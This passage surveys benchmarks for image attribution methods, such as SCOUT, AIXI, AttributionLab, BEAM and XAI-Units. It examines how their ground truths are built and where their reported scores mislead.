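*SCOUT* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2020) derives its ground truth from object parts. Its method explains why the network chose one species over another, for instance a cardinal over a summer tanager. A part is relevant if its attributes differ between the two species. Wang and Vasconcelos compared the attributes for every part and every pair of species, ranked the differences and kept the largest 80% as ground truth. For ADE20K, a collection of scenes with outlined objects, an object is relevant if it occurs in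 scenes of one class and never in scenes of the other. Explanations on ADE20K are scored by IoU.

On CUB-200, *SCOUT* compares its method with an earlier one that searches exhaustively for matching regions, limiting both to a region of about 0.5% of the image. On VGG16, *SCOUT*'s method reached a precision of 0.84 against 0.76 when the second species was random, and 0.64 against 0.56 when it was one that a weaker network had confused with the first. If 80% of all combinations count as relevant, pointing at any bird part would score about 0.80 for a random pair of species, on the usual definition of precision. The 0.84 is then only slightly better than chance. The comparison with similar species is more informative, since fewer of their parts differ.

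This ground truth is data-based, so it doesn't show which of these parts, if any, the network uses.

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) measure importance on the network itself, using 16 equal patches of each ImageNet photograph instead of object parts. They blank out one patch at a time and correlate the drops in the network's output with the heatmap's sum in each patch. As with the birds, they first train the network on such images, with one random patch missing from half of them. They avoid cutting out the object's parts because a hole in the shape of a wing would reveal that a wing had been there. Equal patches also remove the advantage of large parts, but the test doesn't measure the joint effect of several patches or differences in importance within a patch.

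On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients had a rank correlation of 0.20 with the measured drops, or 0.26 when it used a random reference image, and Grad-CAM had 0.24. On the scale of the bird benchmark, these would be correctness scores of about 0.60 to 0.63, so low scores like those for the birds aren't limited to artificial images. BagNet, whose patches act separately, again did better, at 0.80. With 64 patches instead of 16, most methods fell to between 0 and 0.06, too close together to distinguish with this test.

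## Exact and signed values from known functions and hand-built networks

Measuring a part's importance by removing it requires a way to remove it cleanly and a network that still works properly without it. Researchers need neither if they know in advance what the network computes. They can write down a function, label artificial images with it and train a network to reproduce it, or they can set the network's weights by hand. The ground truth can then give every pixel a signed number, but researchers still need a rule for deriving those numbers from the computation.

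### Circles against squares

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, wanted a test for networks that compare patterns in climate data. Their images have 65 by 65 pixels and contain circular and square frames of random size and position. The network decides which kind of frame covers more area. Each pixel $i$ gets the value

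$$C_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{in a square frame} \\ -1 & \text{in a circular frame} \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere,} \end{cases}$$

and the sum $Y$ of these values is the squares' area minus the circles'. In one image the squares cover 270 pixels and the circle 180, so $Y = 90$ and the answer is "squares". The values $C_i$ are also the signed map for that answer, with a blank image as the baseline. A convolutional network trained on 450,000 images answered slightly more than 99% of the test images correctly.

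Mamalakis and colleagues treat $Y$ as a sum of separate contributions, one per pixel. The signs in their map are reasonable, but the equal sizes are a convention, because whether a pixel counts as $+1$ or $-1$ depends on its neighbours, as they point out. If the two squares have 135 pixels each, and deleting four corner pixels makes one of them count as a circle, $Y$ falls from 90 to $135 - 180 - 131 = -176$. Deleting those four pixels changes $Y$ by 266, although their values in the map add up to 4.

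The table shows how closely the heatmaps for two example images correlated with the map.

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LRP, composite rule | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| LRP, composite rule with even spreading in the lowest layers | about 0.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, Gradient×Input, Deep SHAP | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | about 0.4 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 0.1 to 0.2 |

The positive-only rule gives every pixel the same sign as the class score, so it marked both circles and squares as evidence for the answer. The composite rule uses the positive-only rule only in the convolutional layers and keeps negative contributions in the later layers. It got the signs right and produced smooth heatmaps, which helps because the ground-truth map is constant within each frame.

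Mamalakis and colleagues then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer to compensate, so the network's outputs stayed the same. Frame pixels now had the value 0 and the background −1. Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and most versions of LRP highlighted the frames' perimeters but assigned no relevance to their interiors. This is a defect in Gradient×Input, which multiplies by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients missed the interiors because it still used an image of zeros as its baseline, while the ground truth now used a baseline of −1. Frame pixels were also 0, so they did not differ from the image of zeros and received no relevance.

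### Adding sizes to the signs

The AIXI datasets are an attempt to fix the size of each contribution too. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, made 50,000 training images for each of two datasets. AIXI-Shape has circles, squares and crosses, with at most two of each, and AIXI-Color has circles in three shades. For three kinds of object, the simplest labelling function is

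$$F = 0.55\,g_1 + 0.27\,g_2 + 0.18\,g_3,$$

where $g_k$ is the number of objects of kind $k$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights serve as the ground truth for each kind's importance.

A weight belongs to a kind of object, but a heatmap has a value for each pixel. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues write only that an object's position and its weight give the pixel values, and they then compare the two maps as probability distributions. This leaves at least two readings. Take a circle of 100 pixels with weight 0.55 and a cross of 400 pixels with weight 0.18:

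| How the weight reaches the pixels | Circle's share of the map | Cross's share |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel gets the object's full weight | 43% | 57% |
| The object's pixels divide the weight | 75% | 25% |

The first row has the same size bias as the bird silhouettes and makes the cross look more important than the circle. Only the second row keeps the function's proportions.

Even then, a weight does not always equal a contribution. Another AIXI function replaces each $g_k$ with $\sin(\pi g_k/2)$. If one circle means $g_1 = 0.5$ and two mean $g_1 = 1$, then with a weight of 0.55 the first circle adds 0.39 to the output and the second adds only 0.16. With two circles in the picture, removing either lowers the output by 0.16, and an even split would give each 0.275, so neither method gives a circle a contribution of 0.55.

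The function for classification has a worse problem. It assigns class 1 if $g_1 - 0.5\,g_2 \geq 0$, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe as having more objects of the first kind than of the second. If the first kind is circles and the second is squares, one circle is always enough to reach zero, because AIXI-Shape allows at most two squares. The class is therefore 0 when there are squares but no circle, and 1 otherwise. A network can get every label right without counting anything, and in a picture with a circle the squares have no effect on the class.

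### Checking the answer key with a pupil's work

To confirm that their ground truth was right, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared it with heatmaps from LIME, which they chose because it is widely used and treats the model as a black box. They changed LIME to hide whole objects instead of irregular patches. With up to six objects, there are at most $2^6 = 64$ combinations, so LIME no longer needed random sampling.

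They measured the earth mover's distance, where 0 is best. With the fewest samples, it ranged from 0.29 to 0.87, depending on the dataset and the function. With the full set, it fell to 0.04 to 0.09 when the function itself served as the model, and 0.07 to 0.09 for trained networks. They conclude that the ground truth is correct.

The argument is circular because it takes LIME's heatmaps moving closer to the ground truth as evidence that more samples make LIME more faithful, then uses the agreement of faithful LIME to support the ground truth. LIME is also one of the methods that such a benchmark is supposed to judge. If LIME and the ground truth shared a mistake, comparing them would not reveal it. For the linear function, agreement is almost guaranteed, because LIME fits a linear model to the outputs and so recovers the function's coefficients.

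The distances are also less impressive than they look, since LIME received the objects' outlines and could hardly put relevance anywhere else. Suppose a circle and a cross of equal size lie 50 pixels apart and should receive 75% and 25% of the relevance. If a heatmap ignores the weights and gives each object half, correcting it means moving a quarter of its mass 50 pixels, or about 12.5 pixels on average. Dividing this by the image's 180-pixel diagonal gives 0.07, as good as the best result for a trained network. A control with equal weights would have shown how much of the agreement depends on getting the shares right.

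A better check would have been to remove one object and measure how the trained network's output changed, much as in Miró-Nicolau's later work on silhouettes. For the linear function, this would probably have supported the weights for whole objects, because an accurate network must also give the right output when an object is missing. It would not have shown which pixels of a cross the network uses to recognise it.

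### A network that counts colours

Researchers build networks by hand because a trained network may ignore some of the pixels that are meant to determine its output. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a network trained on two images, each with one object in the centre and another at the edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did so when shown only the edge objects, but with only the central objects it did no better than guessing. Two training images are an extreme case, so the experiment gives little indication of how often networks ignore part of the intended evidence.

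In the main *AttributionLab* task, each image has four patches in four different colours on a dark grey background, and the network names the colour with the most pixels. Its building block is the ReLU, a unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For whole numbers, the expression

$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $I_{>127}$ from $I_{>126}$ (and applying another ReLU) gives a detector for exactly 127. Three such detectors, one per colour channel, recognise a colour when all three respond. Further layers add up the matching pixels, and a softmax turns the four counts into probabilities.

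The ground truth is $+1$ for pixels of the winning colour, $-1$ for pixels of the other three colours and 0 for the background. Zhang and colleagues compare a heatmap's positive values with the $+1$ pixels and its negative values with the $-1$ pixels. They also make a comparison that ignores signs. For each comparison, they calculate precision (mass accuracy on absolute values) and recall (the heatmap's average strength over the mask) and combine them into an F1 score. A method passes if its F1 score is at least 0.5.

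- Deep SHAP passed when signs didn't count and failed on both the positive and the negative mask. It found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.
- Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed with the true background colour as the reference, (20, 20, 20), and failed with black, (0, 0, 0), which looks almost the same.
- LIME passed or failed depending on the software that cut the image into patches.
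- Grad-CAM passed on the positive mask, after Zhang and colleagues smoothed the mask to suit its coarse heatmaps. It cannot return negative values.

The failure with black is partly built into the network. Trained networks often behave oddly on inputs unlike their training data, and Zhang and colleagues imitate this by adding channels that respond to any unfamiliar colour, including black, and disturb the counts.

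The map can be inexact even when every weight is known. Zhang and colleagues state that every coloured pixel affects the output equally, which is true of the counts. But the negative values exist only because of the softmax, where the effects are very unequal. With counts of 10, 9, 3 and 2 used directly as class scores, the winner's probability is 0.73. The map gives $-1$ to pixels of both the second and third colours, but removing a pixel of the second colour raises that probability by 0.149, while removing one of the third raises it by 0.0003.

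### A correlation of 0.02

Because the masks in *AttributionLab* are known, Zhang and colleagues could also use them to check tests that need no mask. They ranked eight explanation methods by F1 on the positive mask, then by Insertion, which adds pixels in the heatmap's order. The rank correlation was 0.02. They also ran the matching Deletion test and Sensitivity-N, which removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the heatmap's sum over each set follows the change in output.

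The published correlations do not match the rankings printed with them, so the table gives both versions.

| Correlation with the mask-based ranking | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar colours disturb the network, as published | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| The same, recalculated from the printed ranks | −0.36 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Without the disturbance, as published | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
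| The same, recalculated from the printed ranks | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

In both versions, agreement is better without the disturbance, which supports the claim that unfamiliar inputs mislead these tests. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because with eight methods a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 before it is unlikely to be chance. The upper half of the table uses the positive mask and the lower half uses the mask that ignores signs, so two things changed at once. The appendix also describes the supposedly undisturbed network as still sensitive to unfamiliar colours, which contradicts the main text.

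The 0.02 result depends on the black replacement pixels. Insertion started from a black canvas, which is an unfamiliar input for this network, whereas a canvas in the background colour would have been harmless. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists design choices that affect such tests, including the replacement strategy, the size of the removed regions and the choice between the predicted and the true class.

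In another *AttributionLab* setting, the correlations are 0.94, 0.98 and 1.00. The network counts white pixels and returns the remainder after division by 30, so 100 white pixels give 10. Removing 30 white pixels leaves the output unchanged, so an ordinary removal test would not work. Zhang and colleagues therefore change one pixel at a time and count how many of these changes alter the output. They note that this count equals the number of white pixels changed. Since the mask consists of the white pixels, the adapted test nearly repeats the scoring of heatmaps against the mask, and near-perfect agreement is expected.

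### Logic gates for pixels

In BEAM, presented in August 2026, Brandt and colleagues build a convolutional network or a vision transformer by hand. They report that explanation methods explain positive and negative pixels with unequal accuracy, misrepresent non-linear relationships, and do not show when an image belongs to a class because something is missing. *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev, 2023) describes what is evidently an earlier version, with only a convolutional network.

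That network works like a logic circuit. Small patterns form concepts, and concepts at certain positions form classes. One class requires a concept at two positions, another at exactly one of the two, and another at none of four. Each neuron is a logic gate with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1:

| Gate | Output before limiting it to the range from 0 to 1 | How influence passes back |
|---|---|---|
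| A and B | $a + b - 1$ | in full to both inputs |
| A or B | $a + b$ | divided among the active inputs |
| not A | $1 - a$ | in full |

The influence that reaches a pattern is then multiplied by the detector's weights and the pixel values. For a typical row of three pixels with values ½, 1 and ½, and detector weights 1, 0 and −1, the ground truth is ½, 0 and −½. The brightest pixel gets zero relevance, and the other two cancel. Brandt and colleagues did this deliberately, to make the network more like a trained one.

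Compactness and completeness are scored separately for each sign. Compactness is roughly the share of the heatmap's relevance that lies on pixels that matter, and completeness is 1 minus the average error over those pixels. The results are from 2023 and cover six of the fourteen methods.

| Method | Compactness, positive | Completeness, positive | Compactness, negative | Completeness, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
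| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.86 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

SmoothGrad and Guided Backprop give negative values to many pixels that do not count against the class, and a score that ignores signs would hide this. Integrated Gradients, however, does well on both signs. Brandt and colleagues note that the method's black reference image suits this network whenever a class requires a concept to be present.

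Grad-CAM's compactness score of 1.00 on negative pixels is an artefact of the formula, which gives full compactness to any heatmap with no negative values because it has none in the wrong place. Averaging compactness and completeness then gives Grad-CAM about 0.59 on negative pixels, higher than Guided Backprop's 0.52, even though Grad-CAM never marks a pixel as negative.

None of the fourteen methods fully explained the class defined by four absences. The "not" gate shows why, since it outputs 1 when $a = 0$, but Gradient×Input returns zero because the input is zero. Integrated Gradients with a black reference also returns zero, because the concept is missing from the black image too. With a reference image that contains the concept, it would return $(0-1)\times(-1) = 1$. Integrated Gradients can therefore reveal that an absence matters, but only if the user already suspects this and chooses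 the reference accordingly.

### Dividing credit between inputs

Brandt and colleagues leave some images out of their tests because the ground truth would be ambiguous, for instance when a class forbids a concept that itself contains an "or". Ambiguity also arises outside those images. For example, the function $f = x_1 x_2$ outputs 1 at the point $(1, 1)$ and needs both inputs to do so. With a baseline of 0, removing either input lowers the output by 1, so removal gives each input a value of 1.

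The Shapley value adds the inputs one at a time, in both orders. Whichever comes first adds nothing and the other adds 1, so the average is ½ each. Integrated Gradients moves both inputs from 0 to 1 together. At the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2 = \alpha$, and

$$\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The agreement between the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients is a coincidence of this example, as a slightly different function shows.

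| Rule | $x_1 x_2$ | $x_1^2 x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one input | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Integrated Gradients | ½ and ½ | ⅔ and ⅓ |
| Gradient×Input | 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 |

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that the Shapley value divides an interaction equally among the inputs involved, whatever power each is raised to. Integrated Gradients gives more to the input with the higher power, and the function alone doesn't determine which division is correct.

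The attribution also depends on the reference point. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with reference $(1, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, since only $x_2$ differs from the reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two such explanations is correct until someone has fixed the rules, and recommends that researchers report their choices.

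Benchmark designers have to fix them too, and their choices differ. The "and" gate of Brandt and colleagues gives each input full credit, whereas *XAI-Units*, which also has hand-built networks, divides the credit equally. Rescaling the maps doesn't remove the difference when a function mixes interactions with single inputs. *Shapley Sets* (2023) uses the example $f = x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$. Equal division gives every input 1, although changing $x_2$ or $x_3$ has twice the effect of changing $x_1$. Full credit gives 1, 2 and 2. *Shapley Sets* proposes giving $x_2$ and $x_3$ a joint, undivided credit of 2. This is attractive for images where the interacting pixels form one object, such as a cross, because designers don't have to assign a value to each pixel.

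In another *XAI-Units* test, the ground truth depends on the order in which inputs are removed. A switch $c$ sets the weight of an input $x$, say 1 when off and 3 when on. With $x = 1$ and the switch on, the output is 3.

| Order of removal | Credit for $x$ | Credit for the switch |
|---|---|---|
| $x$, then the switch (*XAI-Units*) | 3 | 0 |
| The switch, then $x$ | 1 | 2 |
| Average of both orders | 2 | 1 |

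The published definition assigns the switch zero relevance, although the switch triples the output. On the hand-built network for this test, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.000, while a sampled version of the Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which inputs can be removed, had an error of 0.073. The difference reflects the order that the designers chose. For a test with inputs that cancel each other, *XAI-Units* removes the switch-like input first, and the Shapley value did best on that test.

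### Do the results carry over to trained networks?

Zhang and colleagues claim only that if a method is supposed to work on every network of some kind, one failure refutes that, while a pass proves nothing. The logic is sound, but a failure matters only if the built network resembles the ones people explain. They point out that one of their networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many parameters as a small trained classifier. The main difference is that their colour detector is brittle in a way that training rarely produces. It responds to the value 127 but not at all to 126 or 128, and at exactly 127 its gradient depends on which slope the software assigns to a ReLU at zero.

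*XAI-Units* pairs each hand-built network with one trained on the same task, so the two can be compared directly. The table shows average errors (lower is better) for the test with cancelling inputs and for a logical "or".

| Method | Cancelling, built | Cancelling, trained | "Or", built | "Or", trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 3.287 | 0.066 |
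| Shapley value, sampled | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.352 | 0.180 |

Gradient×Input is by far the worst of these methods on the built "or" network, but beats KernelSHAP on the trained one. With cancelling inputs, the error of Integrated Gradients is about three times that of the Shapley value on the built network and roughly equal to it on the trained one. *XAI-Units* suggests the results differ because one input in the built network switches off the neuron that carries the other, so no gradient gets through. A trained network probably spreads the same behaviour over many neurons, which lets some gradient through.

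The trained columns need careful interpretation because their ground truth comes from the intended function, which the networks learned imperfectly. The same doubt affects the *XAI-Units* images, which show shapes on textured backgrounds. Heatmaps put about 95% of their relevance on the shape for a trained convolutional network, but only about 70% for a trained vision transformer. Either the explanation methods work less well on transformers or the transformer used the background. A hand-built transformer like the one in BEAM removes this doubt for its own heatmaps but not for those of trained models.

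Faults that follow from a method's formula carry over best. Mamalakis and colleagues applied the same methods to a network that counts atmospheric rivers, long bands of water vapour, in simulated weather. No ground truth exists for this task, and the network was right only 62% of the time. The positive-only version of LRP still returned a single sign everywhere, as its formula requires. The gradient-based heatmaps were noisier than on the frames, and this network was almost twice as deep. No formula guarantees that rankings and exact scores will carry over, and the *XAI-Units* table shows them changing even when the task stays the same.

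Hand-built networks are also useful for finding bugs, where resemblance to a trained network hardly matters. In one *XAI-Units* network, some inputs add the same amount to every class score. The softmax cancels this amount, so these inputs don't affect the probabilities and should get zero relevance. The DeepLift implementation in Captum, a popular software library, gave them large values, with an average error of 62.9. Captum was applying a normalisation step to the probabilities, although the step was designed for the class scores. Applying it to the class scores reduced the error to 0.000.
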